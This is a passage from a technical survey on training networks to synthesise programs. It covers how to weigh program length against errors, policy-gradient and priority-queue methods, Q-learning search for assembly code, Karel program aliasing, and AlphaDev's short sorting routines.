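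By this calculation, the preference for shorter programs should depend on how often the examples are wrong and how many there are. If 10% of examples were wrong, the penalty for each mistake would be 6.5 bits, and the special case would have to fix four mistakes to be worth adding. If the examples are always right, the penalty is infinite, and the best program is the one with the shortest description among those that fit them all. A special case needed by 1% of inputs isn't worth adding after 100 examples, when it fixes about one mistake, but it is after 300, when it fixes about three.

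The Bayesian information criterion, a standard statistical measure, makes this trade-off with a penalty for each parameter that grows with the logarithm of the number of data points. Bastiani, Kirby and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity-Aware Deep Symbolic Regression with Robust Risk-Seeking Policy Gradients*, use it as a reward for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits numerical data. A formula is a small program without loops, so the same learning methods apply. They argue that rewards based on fit alone lead to overly complex formulas, especially with noisy data. Their system recovered more formulas than its competitors when the noise was significant, although it also used a new network and training method. The criterion has no weight to tune, but the designer still decides what counts as a parameter.

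### Trading errors against length in noisy data

Research on learning from partly wrong examples tests these exchange rates directly. Much of it concerns logic programs, which consist of rules built from conditions called literals. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) compares a program of seven literals that fits all four examples with one of three literals that fits three of them. The choice between them depends on the exchange rate between literals and errors. If each literal and each error adds 1 to a program's total, the totals are 7 and 4, so the smaller program is preferred. At 4 bits per literal and 10 per error, the totals are 28 and 22, and the smaller program is still preferred. At 2 bits per literal and 10 per error, the totals are 14 and 16, and the larger program is preferred.

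Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*, replace the one-for-one rate with a full count of bits. In their illustration, the numbers 2 and 5 have some property and 3 does not, and the proposed rule is that prime numbers have it. The rule gets 3 wrong. The complete message takes 17.5 bits:

| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| The rule | 2.0 |
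| How reliable the rule is | 6.5 |
| How many examples it covers | 3.6 |
| Which numbers are in the examples | 2.0 |
| Which of them have the property | 3.4 |

With three examples, most of the message describes the rule's reliability and coverage, so a more elaborate rule gains little. In the experiments, the full count did about as well as the one-for-one cost on noisy data, and better when there were few examples or nearly all were of one kind. This improvement can't all be attributed to the exchange rate, because the full count also penalises rules that cover too many cases, which the one-for-one cost does not.

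The weight on program length sometimes has little effect on the result. *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data* (Handa and Rinard, 2020) minimised the number of wrong characters plus λ times program size on tasks that reformat phone numbers. With up to 54% of the digits in the outputs corrupted, it still recovered a correct program every time, whether λ was 0.001 or 0.1. However, each task had 400 examples, and the solutions on clean data had at most ten parts. Even at λ = 0.1, a ten-part program is penalised only as much as one wrong character, so neither setting penalised length much. The result therefore doesn't show that the weight is unimportant when examples are scarce.

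Their method represents every program up to a size limit and finds the one with the lowest cost, so it can't get stuck on an empty program the way a policy can. A cost that works in this kind of search may still be a poor reward for a learner. *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (2021) replaces λ with a log prior. It groups programs that give the same outputs on the data, picks the group with the best combination of prior and fit, and returns the least complex program in that group.

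### From the best program to a range of programs

If the reward is the log prior plus the log probability of the examples, a policy that maximises it learns to write only the most probable program. That can be misleading when several programs are almost equally probable. The full set of probabilities, after taking the examples into account, is called the posterior. A policy can learn to write each program as often as the posterior says it should if the training objective also includes the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are:

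average reward + entropy = log P(examples) − KL(policy, posterior)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. The probability of the examples doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy does best when it matches the posterior. If two programs fit the examples equally well and one has a description one bit longer, the policy then produces the longer one half as often.

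The optimal policy matches the posterior only if the entropy term has a weight of 1. With a weight of α, it gives each program a probability proportional to the program's posterior probability raised to the power 1/α. At α = 0.01, a typical weight for an entropy term meant only to encourage exploration, one extra bit of length makes a program 2<sup>100</sup> times less likely.

*Deep Variational Inference Symbolic Regression* (Butterworth, Grigorian and DiazDelaO, 2026) tested this on a problem small enough to solve exactly. The data were 11 points from the formula x², and the policy could write only four formulas. The posterior probabilities were 36.1% for x × x, 31.4% for sin(x), 30.6% for x and 2.0% for x + x. The trained policy's median probabilities over ten runs matched the posterior to eight decimal places. Without the entropy term, the ideal policy would always write x × x, even though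 that formula is more likely to be wrong than right. The prior was uniform, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not test a preference for short formulas. The match was worse when formulas could have up to 12 symbols.

*Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (Boussif, Mahfoud et al., 2026) applies the same principle on a larger scale, with a prior that favours short formulas. On 116 physics formulas, its system scored 0.924 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.873 for a reinforcement-learning system that rewards fit alone. Some evolutionary methods scored higher, often with much longer formulas. The posterior was less convincing. On seven small test formulas with 20 data points each, averaging the system's sampled formulas gave worse predictions than a constant guess in five cases.

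Their results also include formulas that are too short. For ρ/√(1 − v²/c²), the system returned ρ/cos(v/c). The two nearly agree at low speeds, differing by about 0.1% when v is 0.3c, but at 0.9c they differ by 30%. In another case, it replaced a formula containing an exponential with the product of two variables, which still explained 99% of the variation in the test data. Boussif and colleagues attribute this to the prior and expect more data to correct it. The prior may not be the whole explanation, because they trained on 10,000 points per formula. Over that many points, leaving 1% of the variation unexplained would usually add far more bits than a few extra symbols would. The search may have missed the true formulas.

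### Using length only to break ties

If length only breaks ties between programs with equal scores, there is no need to choose a weight for it, because a shorter program can never beat a more correct one. The effect of the tie-break depends on how often scores tie. With a graded score, ties are rare until the learner has found several perfect programs, and the tie-break then favors the shortest. With a score of 1 or 0, all failed programs tie, so among them the tie-break favors the empty program.

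Handa and Rinard also used a tie-break on length in an experiment where they deleted a character from each output. With sets of four to seven examples, they measured how many intact examples the search needed to recover the correct program. When the score allowed for exactly one missing character, the search needed none on any of the 16 tasks. With a general measure of spelling differences, the search needed none on eight tasks and two or three on the rest. When the score only counted wrong outputs, the search needed between one and four. The rule for length was the same throughout, so these differences came from how the score treated errors.

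Using length only to break ties between equally scored programs can still slow a search down. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) analyses an artificial problem in genetic programming where the score rises only after a program has gained several useful parts. Each part makes the program longer without improving the score, so the tie-break removes it before the next one arrives. Without the tie-break, the parts can accumulate by chance. The same problem could affect a policy that edits programs if it has to add both a loop and a counter before either is useful.

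The preference helps on simpler problems. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) finds that the preference quickly removes redundant parts from programs, although they stay fairly small without it.

Two related methods also avoid a weight. One limits the number of errors and looks for the shortest program within that limit, which suits a designer who knows roughly how many examples are wrong. The other keeps every program that no other program beats on both correctness and length, and lets a person choose among them. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) calls this Pareto parsimony pressure.

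### What to count as length

Characters are easy to count, but in most languages counting them penalises descriptive names and comments. Counting symbols or lines avoids this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count lines as a rough substitute for computing time, which is not the same as program length.

Handa and Rinard count the nodes of the syntax tree, in which each operation and each value is one node, so a stored piece of text counts as one node however long it is. This does little harm in their language, because without conditionals a program can't store a separate answer for each input. In a language with conditionals, counting nodes would put only a small penalty on hard-coding.

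Description length closes this loophole because every character of a stored answer adds to it. It can also differ between symbols of the same size. In Sharma and colleagues' example, the condition "prime" takes 2 bits because it accounts for 4 of the 16 background facts, while "even" accounts for 6 and takes 1.4 bits. If a system can define new routines, as DreamCoder does, the description length must include their definitions.

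Programs also accumulate code that does nothing. In Abolafia and colleagues' main experiments, every program had exactly 100 characters and there was no length bonus, so most characters were useless. BF offers many ways to fill the space, such as `+-`, which raises a number and lowers it again. A length term removes such padding by giving longer programs less reward. Another option is to forbid padding from the start, as Boussif and colleagues do when they don't let the policy apply a function to its inverse, such as squaring a square root.

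A program can also contain code that looks useless only because no test depends on it, such as a check for an empty list. Removing the check shortens the program without changing its test score, so all six forms reward its removal. A designer who adds a length term therefore needs tests for the unusual cases the program must handle.

### Shaping the policy instead of the reward

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and instead change which lengths the policy tends to write. This approach comes from *Deep symbolic regression* (first published 2019), in which a network writes a formula one symbol at a time. Each symbol fills one gap in the formula. An operator such as + then opens two new gaps, a function such as sin opens one, and a variable opens none. With four operators, four functions and one variable, a policy that picks uniformly adds a net third of a gap per step on average,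 so most formulas keep growing until they reach the length limit.

Making the three kinds of symbol equally likely isn't enough. Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving exploration in policy gradient search*, point out that the average length is then still infinite in theory, and report that most formulas ran up to the limit in practice. They therefore add a soft length prior. Before a chosen position m it makes variables less likely, and after m it makes operators less likely. At position i, it multiplies the odds of the discouraged symbols by

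exp(−(i − m)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how gradual the change is. With their values of m = 10 and σ² = 5, the factor is about 1/12 at positions 5 and 15, and about 1/22,000 for operators at position 20. They tested the prior on 12 standard problems with 100 runs each, alone and together with a change to the entropy term that keeps the policy exploring different first symbols.

| Method | Exact formula found | Average steps | Average length |
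|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.8% | 593 | 19.9 |
| Length prior | 84.0% | 516 | 16.2 |
| Changed entropy term | 86.0% | 546 | 19.2 |
| Both | 88.4% | 429 | 14.1 |

On its own, the length prior made the search faster and the formulas shorter, but it barely changed how often the search succeeded.

Because the reward still measures only fit, it doesn't favor short wrong formulas or push the policy toward the empty program. The prior also discourages formulas that are too short. *Incorporating domain knowledge into neural-guided search* (2021) describes a richer prior of the same type, a language model trained on mathematical expressions from Wikipedia, which makes familiar combinations of symbols more likely. Such priors mainly affect where the search begins, and training can override them if longer formulas fit better. A length term in the reward, however, changes which formula is best.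 A designer who wants the shortest of several correct programs therefore still needs a length term, or at least a tie-break.

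## Training a network to write programs

Around 2018, several groups used rewards to train small networks to write programs, often starting from random weights. Language models have since replaced such networks in most of program synthesis, as *Dr. Boot* (2025) describes, but the training methods are still used for narrower tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Based Symbolic Regression for Load Modeling* (2025) compares two of these methods for finding formulas. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* uses reinforcement learning to train a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to write game strategies.

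### Policy gradient

The network reads the program written so far and outputs a probability for each possible next character. Multiplying these probabilities gives π(p), the probability that the network writes the whole program p. A policy gradient method adjusts the network's weights to raise the average reward, which is the sum of π(p) × r(p) over all programs. There are far too many programs to add up, so the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the right adjustment from a sample:

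adjustment = average over the sampled programs of (r(p) − b) × ∇ log π(p)

The gradient ∇ log π(p) is the direction in which to move the weights to make p more likely. The baseline b is usually a running average of recent rewards. Suppose b is 0.2 and four sampled programs earn 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Their gradients are multiplied by −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so the update works to make the first two programs less likely and the others more likely, the last one most strongly. Without a baseline, two programs that earn 0.9 and 1.0 would get almost the same multiplier, and it would take many samples for the difference to show. As long as b doesn't depend on the current sample, subtracting it from the reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

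The method has several weaknesses when the task is to find one good program. The reward arrives only when the program is finished, so every character gets the same credit, including the one that broke the program. If none of the sampled programs earns a reward, the network has nothing to learn from. A lucky success may also have little effect. If the network writes a correct program with probability one in a million, a single update raises that probability slightly, and the network has to write the program by chance again before it can learn more.

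The average reward may also be the wrong objective. Suppose one network always writes a program that earns 0.7, while 99% of another network's programs earn 0.3 and the other 1% are perfect. The first network has more than twice the average reward, but only the second ever solves the task, after about 100 attempts. *Deep symbolic regression* calls this mismatch the expectation problem.

### Imitating the best programs so far

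Abolafia and colleagues proposed priority queue training, which repeats four steps:

1. The network writes a batch of programs, and the computer scores them.
2. A list called the queue keeps the ten highest-scoring programs found so far, without duplicates.
3. The network trains to imitate the programs in the queue.
4. The network writes a new batch.

The objective in the third step is the average of log π(p) over the ten programs, the same as in ordinary supervised training. A good program stays in the queue until the network finds ten better ones, so the network can keep learning from a single lucky success. The researchers chose ten because the network can too easily memorise a very small queue, while a large one includes too many bad programs. They also added an entropy term to keep the network's choices varied. To speed up training, they ran 32 copies of the system in parallel, each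 with its own queue.

The queue uses only the ranking of the rewards. Doubling every reward would change nothing, and a program with a reward of 0.9 gets no more weight than one with 0.4 if both are in the top ten. This protects training from badly scaled rewards. But the queue removes only programs with identical text, so it could fill up with ten versions of one program that differ only in useless characters.

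### The BF experiment

Abolafia and colleagues tested the method on 26 tasks in BF, the language with eight one-character commands. Every program had exactly 100 characters, which allows about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> programs. They ran each method 25 times per task, with new random weights each time and a limit of 20 million programs per run. A run succeeded and stopped once a program passed all the training tests, and the researchers then also checked that program on the held-out tests. The table gives averages over the tasks, counting each failed run as 20 million programs.

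| Method | Successes on training tests (out of 25) | Successes on all tests (out of 25) | Programs run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority queue | 13.0 | 5.7 | 12.7 |
| Priority queue and policy gradient together | 12.9 | 5.4 | 12.7 |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.6 | 4.3 | 14.5 |
| Policy gradient | 3.3 | 1.5 | 18.4 |
| Random programs | 2.5 | 1.0 | 18.6 |

The queue was clearly the best at passing the training tests, but its lead over the genetic algorithm was much smaller when programs had to pass all the tests. Of the programs that passed the training tests, 44% of the queue's and about half of the genetic algorithm's passed all the tests, so the queue found more programs, but they were no more reliable. One of the genetic algorithm's results must be wrong, because it shows more successes on all the tests than on the training tests, but this affects the average by less than 0.2.

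Policy gradient did little better than writing programs at random. Almost all of its lead came from one task, the function of three true-or-false values, which it solved in 19 runs and random writing solved in none. On the task of computing the length of a list, random writing succeeded in 22 runs and policy gradient in only 17. The researchers tried only 12 combinations of settings for policy gradient, against 60 for the queue and 125 for the genetic algorithm, which may explain part of the gap.

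The averages also combine very different results across tasks. The queue passed the training tests at least once on 17 tasks and all the tests at least once on 12. In every run, it learned to add two numbers correctly. It also passed the training tests in every run for moving the first number of a list to the end, but none of those programs passed all the tests. No method solved halving a number, removing repeated neighbors from a list, or four other tasks. Only the genetic algorithm learned to count the 1s in a list, and it did so in four runs.

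It is unclear why the queue works so well. Abolafia and colleagues suggest that the method finds better programs step by step, with the queue keeping the best programs found so far and the network trying similar ones. They add that BF suits the method because even random programs sometimes earn a reward.

These results provide no evidence about brevity, because all the programs had the same length. The researchers used the length bonus only in separate runs and didn't repeat those runs without it, so they didn't test whether a preference for short programs improves generalisation.

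### Two short programs, one of them wrong

The 11-character program for list reversal came from the runs with the bonus:

`,[>,]+[,<.]`

In BF, `,` reads the next input into the current cell, `.` prints the cell, and `>` and `<` move right and left. A loop in brackets runs until the current cell is zero. When the input has run out, `,` writes a zero. The program handles the list [4, 9, 2] as follows:

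| Code | Effect | Cells afterwards | Printed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,[>,]` | Reads numbers into neighboring cells until it reads a zero | 4, 9, 2, 0 | nothing |
| `+` | Raises the zero to 1 so that the second loop can start | 4, 9, 2, 1 | nothing |
| `[,<.]`, first pass | Clears the cell, moves left and prints | 4, 9, 2, 0 | 2 |
| Second pass | The same | 4, 9, 0, 0 | 2, 9 |
| Third pass | The same | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 9, 4 |
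| Fourth pass | Clears the first cell, can't move left, prints a zero and stops | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 9, 4, 0 |

The final zero presumably marks the end of the list, as it does in the task of printing the word HELLO. The program reverses lists of any length that contain no zeros, and it is shorter than most people's first attempt would be, partly because it uses the read command to clear cells. In a BF interpreter that leaves the cell unchanged at the end of the input, the program would print the 4 forever.

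Another program from the same runs should remove every 1 from a list:

`,-[+.,-]+[,.]`

The first loop lowers each number by one to check whether it was a 1. If not, the program restores the number and prints it. At the first 1, the loop ends, and the second loop copies the rest of the list without checking it. The program correctly turns [5, 1, 7] into [5, 7] but wrongly turns [5, 1, 7, 1] into [5, 7, 1]. If the list contains no 1, the program never stops. It probably passed because each of the few handmade training tests contained exactly one 1. The length bonus may have done harm here, since checking the rest of the list would take more characters.

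### Other ways to learn from rare successes

*Deep symbolic regression* keeps the policy gradient but computes it only from the programs whose reward is in the top fraction ε of each batch, with the lowest reward in that group as the baseline. This risk-seeking version optimizes the average reward of the network's best programs, so the network is not penalized for writing poor ones.

The paper compares training methods on 12 standard formulas, with 100 runs per formula and two million attempts per run. The risk-seeking version found the exact formula in 83.6% of runs, the priority queue in 75.2%, genetic programming in 60.1% and ordinary policy gradient in 46.7%. The three network-based methods used the same network and were tuned over the same number of settings, so this is better evidence against ordinary policy gradient than the BF experiment. For the sum of the first six powers of x,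 ordinary policy gradient succeeded in 1% of runs and the queue in 93%. The researchers plotted the rewards for one formula, the square root of x. Ordinary policy gradient ended with a higher average reward than the risk-seeking version but a worse best formula, which is consistent with the expectation problem.

The queue did worse when the researchers added random noise to the reward. A mediocre program with one lucky score can stay in the queue for the rest of the run, whereas the risk-seeking version draws new programs each time. The same problem could arise whenever a designer tests programs on new random inputs in each batch.

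Another weakness of imitation is that it treats a program that gets the right answer by the wrong method like any other success. Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, give the example of answering "what is two times two" with 2 + 2. They trained a network to answer questions about Wikipedia tables by writing small query programs. The reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the training data included no correct programs.

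Their method stores successful programs but keeps the average reward as its objective, which they split into two parts:

average reward = w × (average over stored programs) + (1 − w) × (average over all other programs)

Here w is the total probability the network gives the stored programs. Within the first part, each program is weighted by its own probability, so improbable programs have little influence. Early in training w is close to zero, and the successful programs in storage would have almost no effect on training. The researchers therefore set a minimum for w, which distorts the objective at first but stops mattering once the network has learned to write the stored programs.

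| Training method | Accuracy on WikiTableQuestions | Accuracy on WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | below 10% | below 10% |
| Imitating all the best stored programs equally | 36.8% | 70.1% |
| Weighted memory | 42.3% | 72.2% |
| Weighted memory without the minimum for w | below 10% | below 10% |

Accuracy also fell below 10% without a search procedure that never tries the same program twice. The system therefore has to find successful programs, not just store them, and the network has to learn from them.

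### Q-learning with a search tree

Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a different kind of learning for assembly code, where the computer can run a program after every line. Q-learning trains a network to predict Q(s, a), the total reward still to come if line a follows the partial program s. After the system tries the line and reaches the longer program s′, the network adjusts its prediction towards

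reward for the line + 0.99 × Q(s′, best next line)

The network can therefore learn from every line, even in programs that fail, and can reuse old attempts many times. However, it learns from its own predictions, which may be wrong. To limit the resulting errors, the system uses the current network to choose the best next line and an older copy to estimate that line's value.

Ordinary Q-learning would start each program from the beginning and usually follow the highest predictions, so it would write many programs more than once. The researchers added a search tree in which every node is a partial program and every branch is a possible next line. The system picks the untried branch with the highest prediction anywhere in the tree, or a random untried branch 10% of the time. After every 100 new lines, it trains the network on 100 batches and updates the predictions for all untried branches.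 Because it tries each branch only once, it would test every program up to the length limit given enough time and memory.

For the tests, they generated 100 random programs for each combination of length and number of instructions, and gave each method 20,000 attempts to find an equivalent. Even in the smallest of these searches, 20,000 attempts cover only 1% of the possible programs. They compared the system with four others:

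- enumeration, which tries all short programs before longer ones
- a simple policy that learns a separate probability for each choice, using REINFORCE
- the same Q-learning network without the tree
- a random search adapted from Stoke, a system that speeds up existing assembly code by making random edits and usually keeping those that improve the score

On programs of three to ten lines, the full system solved at least twice as many tasks as the simple policy did. Adding the tree to Q-learning increased the number of tasks solved by 70–100%. The researchers then removed the tasks that a search can solve by always adding the highest-scoring line. The system solved 40–50% of the remaining three-line tasks when it had few instructions to choose from, but only about 9% when it had all 17.

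The random search was competitive when the length limit matched the true length of the program. When the limit was three lines too high, the random search lost 50–80% of its successes, while the full system lost 10–50%. With four or more instructions, the random search solved no tasks in 20,000 attempts. With a million attempts, it did better than the full system on tasks with two instructions and equally well on tasks with three, but it still solved none with all 17.

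These comparisons count attempts, which favors the learning system. Training the network and updating the predictions take much longer than running a few lines of assembly code, so the random search could make many more attempts in the same time. The Q-learning system is therefore preferable mainly when running a program takes a long time. The tasks were also random programs without loops or conditionals, and the stopping rule may have let some wrong programs count as solutions.

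### Starting from supervised training

All of these systems had to find their first successes without seeing a correct program. When example programs are available, the network can first learn to imitate them. Bunel and colleagues did this for Karel, the language for steering a robot around a grid, and then used reinforcement learning to correct a flaw in supervised training.

The flaw is that many programs can meet the same specification, which the researchers call program aliasing. In their example, one program makes a robot put down a marker, move forward and turn left, and repeats this four times. The robot walks around a small square and ends where it started. Another program repeats the same commands while the robot's cell has no marker. On an empty grid it also stops after four rounds, when the robot returns to its first marker, so both programs meet the specification. They behave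 differently only if one of the four cells already has a marker.

Different programs can behave identically on every grid. For instance, adding a left turn followed by a right turn never changes the result, so each correct program has infinitely many correct variants. Supervised training raises the probability of the one program in the training data and, because probabilities add up to 1, lowers the probability of the alternatives, including correct ones. If the network is instead rewarded for passing the tests, all correct programs earn the same reward.

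The researchers first tried REINFORCE, but a network with supervised training tends to write the same few programs repeatedly, so its samples contain little information. They then used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial programs at each step and returns a list of likely complete programs. The system scales the probabilities of these programs to add up to 1 and uses them to calculate the average reward exactly. This removes the sampling noise but ignores every program outside the list.

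They also tried to encourage variety by rewarding the best of C programs instead of a single one. If f is the total probability of the failing programs on the list, the objective is 1 − f<sup>C</sup>, the chance that at least one of C attempts succeeds. When C is 5, raising the chance of success per attempt from 20% to 30% raises the objective from 0.67 to 0.83, while going from 80% to 90% adds almost nothing. Training therefore concentrates on tasks the network rarely solves, and on other tasks it puts little pressure on the network to settle on one program.

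The table shows how often the network's most probable program passed all six tests, after training on a large and a small set of example programs. All versions began with supervised training.

| Further training | 1 million examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 12.6% |
| REINFORCE | 68.4% | 0% |
| Beam search | 75.7% | 25.3% |
| Beam search, rewarding the best of several | 76.2% | 23.7% |
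| The same, with a reward for finishing in fewer steps | 77.1% | 24.2% |

Reinforcement learning on the beam search results doubled the success rate on the small set and added about four percentage points on the large one. REINFORCE made the network worse on both sets, possibly because the researchers' formula has no baseline, which makes the updates noisier. The effect of the reward for finishing quickly is too small to rely on, because with about 2,500 test tasks, a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance.

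The gains from reinforcement learning disappear when the network can make many attempts. With supervised training alone, at least one of the network's 50 most probable programs was correct for 86.4% of tasks. After reinforcement learning with beam search, the figure fell to 83.5%, because the top programs had become variants of one another that differed by useless turns. Rewarding the best of several programs raised it to 85.9%. If a user can test 50 programs and discard those that fail the examples, supervised training alone may be the better choice.

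Later work shows that accuracy also depended heavily on the test data and the system's design. *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (2019) reports much lower accuracy for these Karel models on test tasks with a more even mix of programs and grids. *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2021) lists three newer systems that reached between 81.3% and 86.0% on the original tests by using or predicting the results of running the program.

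*Latent Execution* also describes a simpler method, which retrains a network on correct programs it has written itself. The trained network writes a new program for every training task. If the program passes all the tests, it replaces the original, and the network is trained again on the revised set. One round raised accuracy on Karel from 86.0% to 89.3%, and a second round added almost nothing. The new programs were often shorter than the randomly generated originals, and nearly half had no loops or conditionals, although nothing in the training rewarded brevity. In the second round they became slightly more complex, because some needed an extra check for a situation that the examples didn't cover.

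Reinforcement learning doesn't always improve a network already trained with supervision. *Automatic Program Synthesis of Long Programs with a Learned Garbage Collector* (2018) reports several failed attempts, including one that made training extremely unstable. The paper suggests this may be because randomly generated example programs don't reflect any consistent policy that further training could build on. This can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning helped Bunel and colleagues, whose examples were also random.

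### Choosing a method and recognising failure

The choice of training method depends first on whether example programs are available or easy to generate. If they are, supervised training should come before reinforcement learning. Bunel and colleagues couldn't get good results from reinforcement learning alone, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that industrial developers mostly use it to refine models that can already program.

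When there are no examples to train on, a priority queue is a reasonable start for a single task with a graded and repeatable score. The risk-seeking policy gradient is safer if the score varies between tests. Q-learning with a tree requires a language in which unfinished programs can run. Ordinary policy gradient is better suited to training one network to solve many tasks with a single attempt at each, because the average reward is then the designer's goal, but it needs a memory or supervised training to get started. In every case, it is worth running random search and a genetic algorithm for the same computing time, because without random programs for comparison, policy gradient's 3.3 successes in the BF experiment would look like evidence of learning.

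The easiest failure to detect is that no program ever earns a reward. A designer can check for this before training by sampling, say, a million programs from the untrained network. If none scores higher than an empty program, training is unlikely to help, and the task needs a more gradual score, a smaller language, easier versions to start with, or some example programs. A queue can hide this problem because it always contains ten programs for the network to imitate, even if they are all worthless.

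Collapse to one program is harder to see, because the average reward may keep rising. Running the programs in a batch on the same inputs and counting the different sets of outputs is a better check than counting different texts, since the network can change a program's text by adding useless turns or characters. If the count falls to one or two before the task is solved, a stronger entropy term or a reward for the best of several programs may help. Another option is to remove programs with identical outputs from the queue, keeping the shortest of each group.

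To detect forgetting, the designer can store the best program found so far and track the probability that the network gives it. If that probability falls and no better program has been found, the network is forgetting. When the goal is a single program, forgetting only wastes time, because the stored program is still there. If the network has to solve new tasks, however, forgetting can undo its earlier training, as may have happened when the Karel network fell from 12.6% to zero during training with REINFORCE. The designer should then return to an earlier copy of the network and continue with smaller updates, mixing in some of the original examples or stored successes.

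## A worked case: short sorting routines in assembly language

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev is the best-documented case of a network trained without example programs and rewarded for writing programs that are both correct and short. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues applied it to routines that sort a few numbers (*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Standard libraries run such routines constantly, because they sort a long list by splitting it into very short ones. Programmers had already optimised these routines heavily, so AlphaDev had strong benchmarks to beat.

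### Programming as a one-player game

Each move in the game appends one instruction for an x86 processor. Most instructions do one of three things:

- copy a number between memory and a register, one of the processor's own storage slots, or between two registers
- compare two numbers
- copy a number only if the last comparison had a certain result (a conditional move)

The state consists of the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after running it on the test lists. One part of the reward compares the output with the correctly sorted lists. The other penalises length or, in some experiments, running time. The game ends after a limited number of moves.

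For three numbers, 13 test lists cover every case, because only the order of the numbers matters. There are six orders without ties and seven with ties. A program that only compares and copies can't pass all 13 by hard-coding, so passing them proves that it sorts any three numbers.

AlphaDev chooses each instruction by Monte Carlo tree search, the method used in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Before adding an instruction, it simulates many continuations of the current program. The simulations follow the policy at first and gradually shift towards continuations for which a value network predicts a high total reward. AlphaDev then picks an instruction with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that tried it. Training adjusts the policy to match these counts, so that later searches try fewer poor instructions.

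The researchers also removed illegal and redundant moves. For example, a program must read memory locations in order and can't make two comparisons in a row. Training used up to 16 cores of Google's specialised chips, with up to 512 further processes playing games, and took at most two days per task.

The human benchmarks are sorting networks, which compare pairs of numbers in a fixed sequence, whatever the input, and swap any pair that is out of order. They need no branches, the points where a program jumps to different code depending on the data. Variable sorts accept any list up to a given length, so they need branches. Their benchmark checks the length of the list and jumps to the matching network.

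| Routine | AlphaDev (instructions) | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 |
| Variable sort 3 | 21 | 33 |
| Variable sort 4 | 37 | 66 |
| Variable sort 5 | 63 | 115 |

The variable sorts can be shortened more because the human version contains a separate network for each length. AlphaDev's variable sort 4 shares code between lengths. It sorts the first three numbers and then, if there is a fourth, puts it in place with a simplified routine.

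### The instruction that AlphaDev saved

A sorting network is built from comparators, each of which puts two numbers in order. A comparator normally takes four instructions: one to copy a number to a spare register, one to compare the two numbers, and two conditional moves to exchange them if necessary. Sort 3 needs three comparators, plus three instructions to load the numbers from memory and three to store them, for a total of 18 instructions.

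Call the numbers A, B and C. The first comparator orders B and C, so from then on B is at most C. The other two comparators then produce these outputs:

| Position | Sorting network | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| First | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| Second | max(min(A, C), B) | the same |
| Third | max(A, C) | the same |

Since B is at most C, the smaller of A and B is also the smallest of all three. The sorting network copies min(A, C) before its last comparison. AlphaDev's routine skips this copy and uses a register that still holds A, a change the researchers call the swap move. If A is at most B, that register already holds the smallest number, and otherwise B replaces A. For the list [4, 9, 2], the first comparator changes B to 2 and C to 9. The second puts 9 last, and comparing A with B then puts 2 first and 4 second.

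In *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024) studied AlphaDev's programs and showed that their savings for up to eight numbers follow a general rule. A comparator doesn't need its copy instruction if the register last used for the same position is certain to hold the right value already. A logical solver can check this for any sorting network. Their method matched AlphaDev for three, four, six and eight numbers and beat it for seven, using 74 instructions instead of 76. For five numbers it needed 43 instructions instead of 42, because AlphaDev had also reused a register filled while loading the input. They applied the rule to networks for up to 128 numbers. Unlike AlphaDev, the method needs a sorting network to start from.

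### When shorter means faster

The length penalty was meant to make the routines fast. Counting instructions takes almost no time, while measuring speed is slow and the results vary between runs. To check whether length could stand in for speed, Mankowitz and colleagues generated correct programs of different lengths and timed them. For branch-free routines sorting three to seven numbers, the correlation between length and running time was between 0.98 and 1.00. For variable sorts of up to three, four and five numbers, it was 0.65, −0.02 and −0.68. In the last case, longer programs tended to be faster, so a length penalty would have favoured the slower ones.

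Branches weaken the link between a routine's length and the number of instructions it runs, for two reasons. First, a processor runs every instruction of a branch-free routine, but only some of those in a routine with branches. If a routine has one branch of 10 instructions for short lists and another of 40 for long ones, it contains at least 50 instructions, but no list requires all 50. Second, sharing code between the branches would shorten the program, but might make the processor run more instructions for some lists.

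The other reason is that a processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts on the next instructions before the outcome is computed. According to *CAFS* (2026), a wrong prediction about a comparison stalls a modern x86 processor for more than a dozen cycles. A few extra instructions can therefore be worthwhile if they avoid a branch. In *AVO* (2026), an AI agent sped up a routine for graphics processors by replacing a branch with a calculation that always runs.

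Even without branches, length is only a rough guide to speed. Ullrich and Hack (2025), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, found all 5,602 of the shortest routines for sorting three numbers with the same basic instructions as AlphaDev, each 17 instructions long. In a test on random lists, the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds in total and the slowest 10.9. AlphaDev's routine took 6.7 milliseconds, and more than a quarter of the others were faster. The differences shrank when the routines were part of a complete sorting program, where AlphaDev's took only 4% longer than the fastest.

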